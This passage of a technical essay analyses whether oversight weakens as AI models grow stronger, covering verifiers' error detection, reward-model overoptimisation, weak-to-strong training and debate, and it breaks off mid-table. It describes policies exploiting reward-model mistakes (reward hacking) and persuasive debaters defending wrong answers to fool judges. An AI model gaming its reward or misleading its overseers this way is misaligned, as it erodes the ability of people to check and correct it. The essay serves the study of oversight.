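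Something similar could have happened with Zhou and colleagues' verifiers. Suppose that a verifier gives each answer an internal score and accepts those above a cut-off, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, lowering the cut-off until it accepts 83% of wrong answers would also make it accept 99.7% of right ones. The verifier would look far worse at catching errors even though the two distributions were as far apart as before.

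True acceptance rates approached 100% for the strongest policies, so leniency might account for much of the drop, but this depends heavily on the exact rate. If the verifier accepted 95% of right answers from both policies, as in the earlier calculation, the distance between the two distributions must have shrunk by about two thirds. Scores could settle this better than published rates from yes-or-no verdicts can.

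A verifier used without adjustment catches fewer errors whatever the cause. But if the cause is leniency, a stricter cut-off for stronger policies could recover some of the loss. Setting that cut-off requires a labelled sample of the new policy's answers. This option isn't available for a fixed test suite, which has no cut-off to adjust.

### Could something else explain the result?

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in more than strength. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, and a verifier may be more likely to miss errors that resemble its own. But detection also fell when the verifier was GPT-4o, which belongs to none of the open model families. The shared developer may therefore have enlarged the drop from 68% to 17%, but it can't be the only reason detection fell.

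Another possible explanation is that Qwen3 is newer than both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, so these verifiers may have been judging an unfamiliar style of answer. Overseers have trouble with unfamiliar policies. Snell and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit with PaLM 2's, probably because the two models write differently. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also warns that reward models trained on one policy's answers often score another's inaccurately.

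Qwen3-235B is at least as new as the policies it judged, yet it still missed more of the stronger policies' errors. This rules out the judge's age as the explanation, but not its resemblance to the policies, since it shares a family with some of the strongest. Iyengar's comparison of two Llama-3.1 models is cleaner because they belong to the same family and generation and differ mainly in size. The effect appeared there too, but only with a fixed passing score.

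The third possibility is that some "wrong" answers are right. A strong policy makes few real errors, so mistakes in the labels make up a larger share of its apparent ones. If a share e of all labels is wrong and the policy is really right on a share p of its answers, the share of its supposed errors that are in fact right is

$$\frac{pe}{pe+(1-p)(1-e)}$$

The table assumes that 2% of labels are wrong and that a verifier always rejects 68% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

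| Baseline accuracy | "Wrong" answers that are in fact right | Measured rejection of "wrong" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 67% |
| 80% | 8% | 63% |
| 95% | 28% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 26% |

Measured detection falls steadily, although the verifier is equally good in every row, because accepting a correct answer that was mislabeled as incorrect counts as missing an error.

How much labelling mistakes affect Zhou and colleagues' result depends on the kind of mistake. If the answer key to a problem is wrong, every policy's right answers to it count as errors. The researchers kept only problems that every policy got wrong at least once, which would retain nearly all the problems with wrong keys while discarding many sound ones. For example, if 2% of the keys were wrong and a fifth of the problems were kept, about 10% of the remaining keys would be wrong. But the researchers drew only one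 supposed error per problem, so at most 10% of a strong policy's supposed errors would be spurious. That would lower measured detection by about 6 points, not 51.

Random grading mistakes could do more damage. If the grader mismarked 2% of answers, a policy that always solves a problem would still have a 73% chance of having at least one of its 64 answers marked wrong. The problem could then stay in the test, with a right answer counted as an error. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk in mathematics by rechecking failed answers with other grading programs and two language models. For mislabelling alone to explain the drop from 68% to 17%, about four fifths of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be right answers. That seems too many, though mislabelling probably explains some of the drop.

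Careful human grading should reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes a long time. Hard2Verify's graders, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, using the official solutions as a reference. Pandit and colleagues also counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, which would complicate a comparison between policies. Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct, wrote the most steps and got the smallest share of them right. If a verifier caught a larger share of Sonnet 4's errors than of GPT-5's, the reason could simply be that Sonnet 4's errors came in longer runs.

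### Overall competence or success on the problem?

In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, "competence" means a policy's average accuracy over a whole subject. The room for improvement, however, is determined by the policy's accuracy on the specific problem the overseer is reviewing. These two accuracies usually rise together on any fixed set of problems, so comparing policies on the same problems can't show which accuracy makes errors harder to detect.

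Another of their analyses separates the policy's competence from the difficulty of the task. It groups problems by each policy's own pass rate, as Snell and colleagues did, and compares a weak, a medium and a strong policy within the same group. Verifiers generally still caught fewer of the stronger policy's errors. A strong policy therefore seems to make subtler errors than a weak one, even when the weak one's problems are easier, so that both fail equally often.

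Comparing policies at the same solve rate doesn't hold difficulty constant, because a problem that a strong policy solves half the time is harder than one that a weak policy solves half the time. This probably doesn't matter much for ordinary verifiers, since difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they detected errors. It might matter for reasoning verifiers, which detected fewer errors on harder problems.

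Snell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a policy's own success rate is a better guide than difficulty. Grouping questions by PaLM 2's pass rate predicted the usefulness of extra computation better than grouping them by human-assigned difficulty levels. But human ratings are a weak baseline, and a fairer test would measure difficulty by averaging over many models, as Zhou and colleagues do. The policy's pass rate also has a built-in advantage, because it directly determines how many right and wrong answers there are to choose between.

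There is less evidence about training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, scientific and general questions with no single right answer. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a response met each one. The standard reward adds up the points for the criteria met. Their alternative uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate a response's overall quality based on which criteria it met.

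They sorted the medical and science criteria into four bands each, according to how often the untrained Qwen3.5-4B failed them. After training, the new reward beat the standard one by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including every band from medium to very hard. This looks like evidence that better oversight helps most where the policy is weak, but it compares two uses of the same judge's verdicts, not oversight with no oversight. The bands also come from a single policy, so they can't separate difficulty from competence any better than Snell and colleagues' groups could.

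The scores before and after training are more useful here because the same judge graded all three policies on the same tasks. Each score is the percentage of criteria met, averaged over four datasets.

| Policy | Before training | Gain, standard reward | Gain, new reward | Unmet criteria removed (standard / new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 20% / 20% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 19% / 19% |
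| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8% / 14% |

The strongest policy gained the least, both in points and as a share of the criteria it had failed to meet. All the policies were trained on the same tasks, so difficulty can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 may not have been worse at judging the stronger policy, though, because training might have been less effective for other reasons. Each result comes from a single training run, and only Qwen3.5-4B reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.5 also supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so a policy that learned to exploit a consistent mistake in its judgements would appear to have improved.

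"Competence rather than difficulty" is therefore a fair description of how well ordinary verifiers detect errors, but it is too strong as a claim about the value of oversight, because filtering depends on t/f and difficulty lowers t. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B's errors with Qwen3-32B's lowered that ratio by about 61%, assuming t stayed at 95%. For greater difficulty alone to lower the ratio as much, it would have to reduce t from 95% to 37%.

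Declines that large can happen in extreme cases. On hard reasoning questions with only three or four possible answers, verifiers did worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers getting the questions wrong themselves and so rejecting nearly every right answer. A stronger policy would answer more of these questions correctly, but such a verifier would reject nearly all of those answers.

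## Do stronger models gain less from a fixed reward model or weak supervisor?

Unlike filtering, training changes the policy. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy learns to produce more answers of that kind. A stronger policy might gain less from a fixed reward model because it has less room to improve, or because it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

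### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early test of both explanations. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained much smaller reward models on this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of responses, then optimised policies from OpenAI's GPT-3 family against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

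For best-of-N, the change in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the policy's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The initial rate of improvement is α, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate as d grows. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls back to zero at d = α/β. The Gaussian selection model has no term like β, so in that model more selection never hurts. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d.

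They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. But its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between its score from the small reward model and its gold score was also almost the same, so it didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller policy did. In the formula, a smaller peak gain at the same d means that α and β were both smaller, in the same proportion.

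This is good but limited evidence for the harmless explanation, since two policy sizes can't establish a trend. The gold model was also no larger than the bigger policy, so its scores may not reflect some of that policy's improvements or subtler flaws. The gold score has no maximum, so we can't calculate what share of errors was removed. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

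### Larger policies and larger judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. In each round of training, the policy wrote two stories for every prompt, the overseer (a language model judge) chose the better one, and the policy became more likely to write stories like it. Some judges answered directly, while others reasoned in writing first. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model.

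With a 4-billion-parameter (4B) judge that reasoned before judging, the 8B policy reached the highest peak rating from the gold model but began to decline at around step 130. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 502. That fall implies that the gold model would rate the step-320 version above the step-460 version about 85% of the time.

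This looks like the faster exploitation that Gao and colleagues didn't find, but they compared peaks by distance from the original policy, while Raychev and colleagues compared them by training steps. A larger policy might peak in fewer steps because it moves further from the original with each one, although larger policies moved less far in Gao and colleagues' study. The early decline also didn't appear with a judge that answered directly, and the 8B policy peaked at step 450 in that case.

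The table shows how judge size and policy size affected the gold rating, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

| Policy | Judge | Judge answers directly | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With judges that answered directly, doubling the policy's size added 178 points and doubling the judge's size added 46. With judges that reasoned first, the gains were 76 and 162. Judges larger than the policy therefore still helped, though the benefit was steadier with direct judges. Going from a 4B to a 14B judge added 163 points with direct judges and 111 with reasoning judges, and the 14B reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8B one. But Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size only with the 4B policy, and the policy's size only with the 4B judge. They didn't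 train an 8B policy with a 14B judge, so we can't tell whether stronger policies benefit more from stronger judges.

The ratings also don't show which policy gained the most, because they measure story quality rather than improvement, and a larger policy probably writes better stories before any training. Each setting had only one run.

Another problem is that the gold model is itself a learned judge. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it agreed with people on the stories the trained policies wrote. In the run with a 4B policy and a direct 4B judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, which a human reader would probably tire of quickly. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from policies trained by direct and reasoning judges, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases,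 little better than chance.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns to give the same labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
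2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best result the student could reach (the ceiling).

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies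 train models. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one of the variants it tried, the confidence term.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a poor measure of whether stronger students benefit less, because its denominator grows with the student's ability. In a made-up example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time.

| Student | Before training | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR | Gain from oversight |
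|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 62% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 8 points |
| Larger | 72% | 74% | 95% | 40% | 2 points |

The larger student is more accurate and beats its supervisor by more (14 points against 10), but its PGR is lower. The last column differs from both the margin and PGR. PGR leaves out how well the student performed before supervision, which we need to know to tell whether oversight added anything. Burns and colleagues had some reason to omit this baseline, since they started from models that had only learned to predict text and might not attempt the task properly without further training.

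With models that already follow instructions, leaving out the student's score before training can hide real damage. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports win rates on two tests of general helpfulness. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 35.2 before training and 23.4 after training on answers by a 3-billion-parameter model that scored about 23. This counts as weak-to-strong generalisation because the student slightly outscored its supervisor, even though its own score fell by 11.8 points. A student can also improve but still score below its supervisor. Preference training raised the small model's own score to 37.8, and a student trained on the improved model's answers scored 35.9, slightly above its starting point.

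The same weak model could still be very useful. The researchers compared the small model before and after its preference training, and generated answers that favoured the words this training had made more likely. They trained the student on these answers, and then trained it to prefer them to its own. The student's average rose by 17.5 points to 52.7. How a developer gets supervision from a weak model can therefore matter more than how weak the model is.

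### Does a wider capability gap help or hurt?

With this improved method, a 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters, so a wider gap reduced the gain for the same student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also concludes that larger students gain more, because training a 7-billion student with a 3-billion supervisor worked better than training a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor. But the supervisor was larger too, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when only the student improves.

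Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a clean test in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They kept the supervisor and the student's size fixed, and varied how much pre-training the student had completed. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, each with a supervisor of about 1 billion parameters from the same family. The task was to predict which of two answers is more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later students beat it, and their accuracy rose for a while before levelling off.

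Yao and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a limit set by the supervisor's systematic bias. In their simplified mathematical model, the student's error can't be guaranteed to fall below a floor that grows with the square of that bias. Another possible explanation is that the students' internal representations may have stopped improving for this task, since the students' accuracy closely tracked how well a simple classifier could read the right answer from those representations (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). In that case, correct labels would have brought the later students little extra benefit either.

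Theory gives reasons to expect either outcome. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor by approximating the average of the many supervisors that the same kind of training could have produced. Averaging cancels their random errors but not the ones they share. In one of the paper's settings, making the student larger is enough to bring it close to that average.

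Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how a more flexible student can do worse. They study linear students, which can reproduce some patterns in the labels but not others. In the simplest case, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = E_{\text{inherited}} + E_{\text{filtered}}, \qquad \text{student} = A + E_{\text{inherited}}$$

where A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits the supervisor's mistakes that it can reproduce and filters out the rest, so it beats the supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A. Making the student more flexible lowers A, but it also lets more of the supervisor's mistakes through. A student that could fit any pattern would copy its supervisor exactly. In this theory, a better student needs representations that fit the truth well and the supervisor's mistakes badly, and extra capacity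 alone doesn't guarantee that.

It also follows that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Earlier experiments they cite likewise found that gains depend on both accuracy and how the two models' strengths complement each other. Developers can't always identify the better supervisor from unlabelled data, however much they have. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors and students make identical predictions but the best weighting of the supervisors differs, so a developer would need some correct labels to tell the situations apart.

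More supervision can also remove the student's lead over its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that excessive training makes a strong model overfit to weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites earlier language-model experiments in which adding labelled examples eventually ended the student's lead, even when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. An experiment that compares students of different sizes at one fixed number of labels could therefore measure their leads at different stages of this process.

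### When a weaker model is the better guide

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of oversight in which a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one. The policy solves a mathematics problem in steps. A second model, the prover, tries many times to finish the solution from just before and just after each step. A step that raises the prover's success rate earns a positive reward. The policy also receives the usual reward for a correct final answer.

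A prover is no use if it is so weak that it fails after every step, which makes them all look worthless, or so strong that it succeeds even after a bad one. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. A prover that makes K attempts with this policy, and succeeds if any of them is right, has a success rate of 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the chance for a single attempt. Its success rates after the two steps differ by 20 percentage points with one attempt, 42 with four, and only 3 with 32. If the policy instead succeeds 80% and 95% of the time after the two steps, the difference is 15 points with one attempt and less than a fifth of a point with four. A strong policy may therefore need a prover that is no better than itself.

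Setlur and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Write A^μ for the progress that a step makes according to the prover, and A^π for its progress according to the policy's own success rate. For a small learning rate γ, they state that one update improves the policy by at least an amount proportional to

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\mu}) + \mathbb{E}(A^{\mu}A^{\pi})\right]$$

The first term is large if the prover distinguishes sharply between the policy's steps, and the second is large if the same steps are good for both models. Let η be the average difference between the two models' success rates, whichever model is stronger. The guaranteed improvement grows at least as fast as η² if the prover distinguishes between steps better than the policy does and the values of individual steps under the two models differ by an amount proportional to η. Doubling the difference in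 strength would then quadruple the guarantee, even when the prover is the weaker model.

The published proof appears to contain a sign error, however. Expanding the same update directly gives an improvement of about

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\pi}) + \mathbb{E}(A^{\mu}A^{\pi})\right]$$

so the variance that matters is the policy's own. A simple case shows why. If the policy is equally likely to succeed after either of two steps, taking the prover's favourite more often can't immediately raise its success rate, however strongly the prover prefers it. The prover can still help through the second term, or by leading the policy towards partial solutions that it later learns to finish. But the η² guarantee doesn't follow, and the case for weaker provers has to rest on the experiments.

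Those experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. When the rewards guided a search through possible solutions, the best prover for the 2B policy was the 9B model, and the best for the 9B policy was the 27B model. For the 27B policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B one. Of the 2B and 9B provers tried in reinforcement learning, the 2B prover worked better for both the 2B and the 9B policy. Both policies overtook their provers within a few updates, but the fixed rewards continued to help.

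The stronger policy also gained more from reinforcement learning with these rewards. The 9B policy improved by 15% and the 2B policy by 11%, compared with the same models before that stage. Both results were more than 7% better than with rewards for the final answer alone. This is an exception to the pattern in Gao and colleagues' results, but it may partly reflect how much room the policies had to improve, since small models from 2024 still failed many competition problems.

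The prover also had help. Setlur and colleagues checked every attempt to finish a solution against a known final answer, so the weak model never had to judge whether anything was correct. They also trained a separate 9B model to predict the prover's progress and used its predictions as the reward. A weak model can thus guide a stronger one when the answers are already known. This is easier than the problem Burns and colleagues set out to study, in which the weak model's own judgement is the only supervision.

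## Does debate help a weak judge less when the debaters are stronger?

Unlike a fixed reward model, a judge in a debate gets help in keeping up with a model that improves, because the stronger model argues on both sides. The debater with the wrong answer becomes better at hiding its mistake, but its opponent becomes better at exposing it. The judge could therefore do better as the debaters get stronger.

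It depends on which side improves more. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing for right answers and one for arguing for wrong answers. When a model debates a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_{\text{right}}-E_{\text{wrong}})/400}}$$

If a debater gains 100 points both when arguing for the right answer and when arguing for the wrong one, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. With debate, model judges scored 76%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the right answer, and people scored 88%, which corresponds to about 350. Stronger debaters raise the judge's accuracy only if they improve more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one.

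### Persuasive debaters and a hidden story

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. To make a debater more persuasive, they generated several arguments and had another model pick the most convincing one (best-of-N), or had a model criticise an argument and then revised it. Neither method used the correct answers.

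The more persuasive a debater was overall, the bigger its advantage when it argued for the truth. On a separate set of 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo also judged more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. The trend also held for two weaker judges.

There is some evidence that human judges are more accurate when the debaters are stronger. When Khan and colleagues replaced their best debater with either of two lower-rated ones, human judges became less accurate. But they used new questions for this test, which may explain some of the drop. Accuracy was also very similar with the two replacements, although their ratings were 139 points apart. Those ratings came from model judges, and are evidently only a rough guide to what persuades people.

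The researchers also read the transcripts of every case that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations from the story, so a stronger debater might have helped.

The quotations matter because the judge couldn't read the story. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and invented fewer. Judges did worse when they saw only the arguments than when they saw both, and did best when they saw only the quotations. Stronger debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding better evidence. That is useful, but it is a different skill from explaining a subtle error to someone who can already see all the evidence.

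### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without a hidden text, and it didn't work. GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself scored below the best ordinary prompting method on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better on general knowledge questions after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than it did alone. The researchers suspected Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments.

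Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely later that year, using nine sets of questions and always Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. On the text-only questions without an article, the effect of debate depended on the judge.

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate without the debate.
- GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate with it.
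- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate with it.

If there is a pattern here, the gain from debate peaks at a moderate capability gap between judge and debaters, because the judge has to need help and still be able to use it.

Kenton and colleagues then kept the judge fixed and varied the debaters, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling. When there was a hidden article, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than in the earlier study. When there wasn't, the debaters' ratings were close together and so were the judge's scores. This is the most direct test of whether stronger debaters help a given judge less, and it found no clear effect in either direction. But it is weak evidence of no effect, because the judge barely distinguished between the debaters.

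The judge's mistakes also had a different cause. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong, and traced 11 of the verdicts to the judge's own logical errors. The honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw. In the debates about the hidden story, the honest debater was usually responsible for the wrong verdict.

### Why debate's lead over consultancy can grow by itself

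Consultancy showed the opposite trend in Khan and colleagues' experiments. As they made the consultant more persuasive, the judge became less accurate. Their explanation is that the models already argued well for right answers, so practice helped them more with defending wrong ones.

There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose the judge sides with the consultant on a share t of the occasions when the consultant is right and a share f of those when it is wrong. The researchers assign each side half the time, so

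$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}, \qquad \text{consultant's win rate } w = \frac{t+f}{2}$$

Since t can't exceed 1, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 3/2 − w once the consultant wins more than half the time. A consultant that wins 75% of the time limits the judge to 75% accuracy, and one that always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Debate has no such limit, because when a model debates a copy of itself, exactly one copy wins, so the win rate averages 50% however persuasive the model is.

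Debate's lead over this kind of consultancy can therefore grow even if debate doesn't improve. In a made-up example, the debate score stays at 75% while a more persuasive model lowers the consultancy score from 65% to 55%. The lead doubles from 10 points to 20, but the judge learns no more from the debate than before. To tell whether stronger debaters help, we need to look at the debate score itself or compare it with a baseline that doesn't get worse.

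Open consultancy is a more realistic baseline, because the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly on a share p of questions, the judge's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = pt + (1-p)(1-f)$$

If the judge believes everything, this is just p, so a more capable consultant still raises accuracy.

When Kenton and colleagues let a consultant model choose which side to argue (open consultancy), judges followed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent challenged the model's choice, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones. Open consultancy was more accurate overall on questions about an article hidden from the judge. On the other questions, the two methods were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, but debate was less accurate with weaker judges.

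The formula shows why debate can catch more errors than open consultancy and still be less accurate. At the model's 84% success rate on text-only questions without an article, each one-point drop in t lowers accuracy by 0.84 points, while each one-point drop in f raises it by only 0.16, so f has to fall by more than 5 points to offset each point that t falls. For a model that is right 95% of the time, f would have to fall by 19 points. As the model improves, it gets harder for debate to beat open consultancy on accuracy, even if the judge in a debate is just as good at spotting errors.

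### Five pairs of newer models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with recent models, let the judge see the whole problem, and dropped the assigned sides. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it didn't choose.

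The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which treats the detection of right and wrong solutions as equally important. For right solutions,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right accepted}}{2 \times \text{right accepted} + \text{wrong accepted} + \text{right rejected}}$$

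The F1 for wrong solutions uses the same formula, but with the number of wrong solutions rejected in place of the number of right solutions accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If a proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 42%, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

The table orders the pairs by how often the debater solves the problems on its own. Gains over consultancy are in macro-F1 points.

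| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

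The debater's solve rate doesn't predict the gain. The three large gains are at the two ends of the table, and the two gains near zero are in the middle. The gap between the two solve rates doesn't predict the gain either. On the programming problems, the first two pairs have almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points) but very different gains, and the third has a wider gap and no gain. Only two pairs attempted the puzzles. Both gained and had much wider gaps, but the type of task could explain their gains instead.

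Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong programs. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the share of wrong programs accepted (f) fell from about 61% in consultancy to 33% in debate, while the share of right programs accepted (t) stayed at about 95%. The ratio t/f, which determines how useful a filter is, rose from about 1.6 to 2.9. With the gpt-oss pair, the ratio hardly changed.

Nearly all of this gain came from the critic's first message, an independent critique of the solution. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems in the three pairs that gained, with no measurable loss in macro-F1. More text in favour of the solution did not have the same effect. Adding a second consultant, with its own solution and defence, made no significant difference for one Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the other.

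### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

We can calculate the critic's margin over the judge from the error rates in the paper's appendix. The table compares this margin with the gain from adding the critic's first message to the solution alone. Both are in macro-F1 points.

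| Debater / judge | Critic's margin over unaided judge | Gain from critic's first message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +16 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | +12 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | −6 | −1.6 |

Ranking the pairs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by gain, and the margin comes close to predicting the size of the gain. But there are only five pairs, and because both columns subtract the same unaided judge's score, they would tend to rise and fall together even if the critic's skill had nothing to do with the gain. If bad luck or a poor prompt lowers the unaided score, both numbers go up.

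One of the programming problems illustrates the second condition. The task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. Working alone, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes must have a total of at least 2n − 1, the judge derived this bound itself and built a three-node test that the program failed.

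The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed the critic's correct warning that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program handled zero as a special case, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge had checked in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Nobody has compared these ratings with a human reader's, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few misread transcripts to explain.

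The experiment can't show whether checking caused the gains, because in the two pairs where the judge didn't check the critic, the critic was also no better than the judge. Even a judge that checked carefully might have gained nothing from such a critic. A cleaner test would give the gpt-oss judge a much better critic and see whether it still failed to check.

### Compared with accepting every answer

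The same appendix can be used to check whether a judge that believes everything would be good enough. The figures below are the percentages of solutions labelled correctly, because macro-F1 penalises such a judge and so can't show this. The runs cover slightly different sets of problems.

| Debater / judge | Accept everything | Judge sees solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own verdict |
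|---|---|---|---|---|---|
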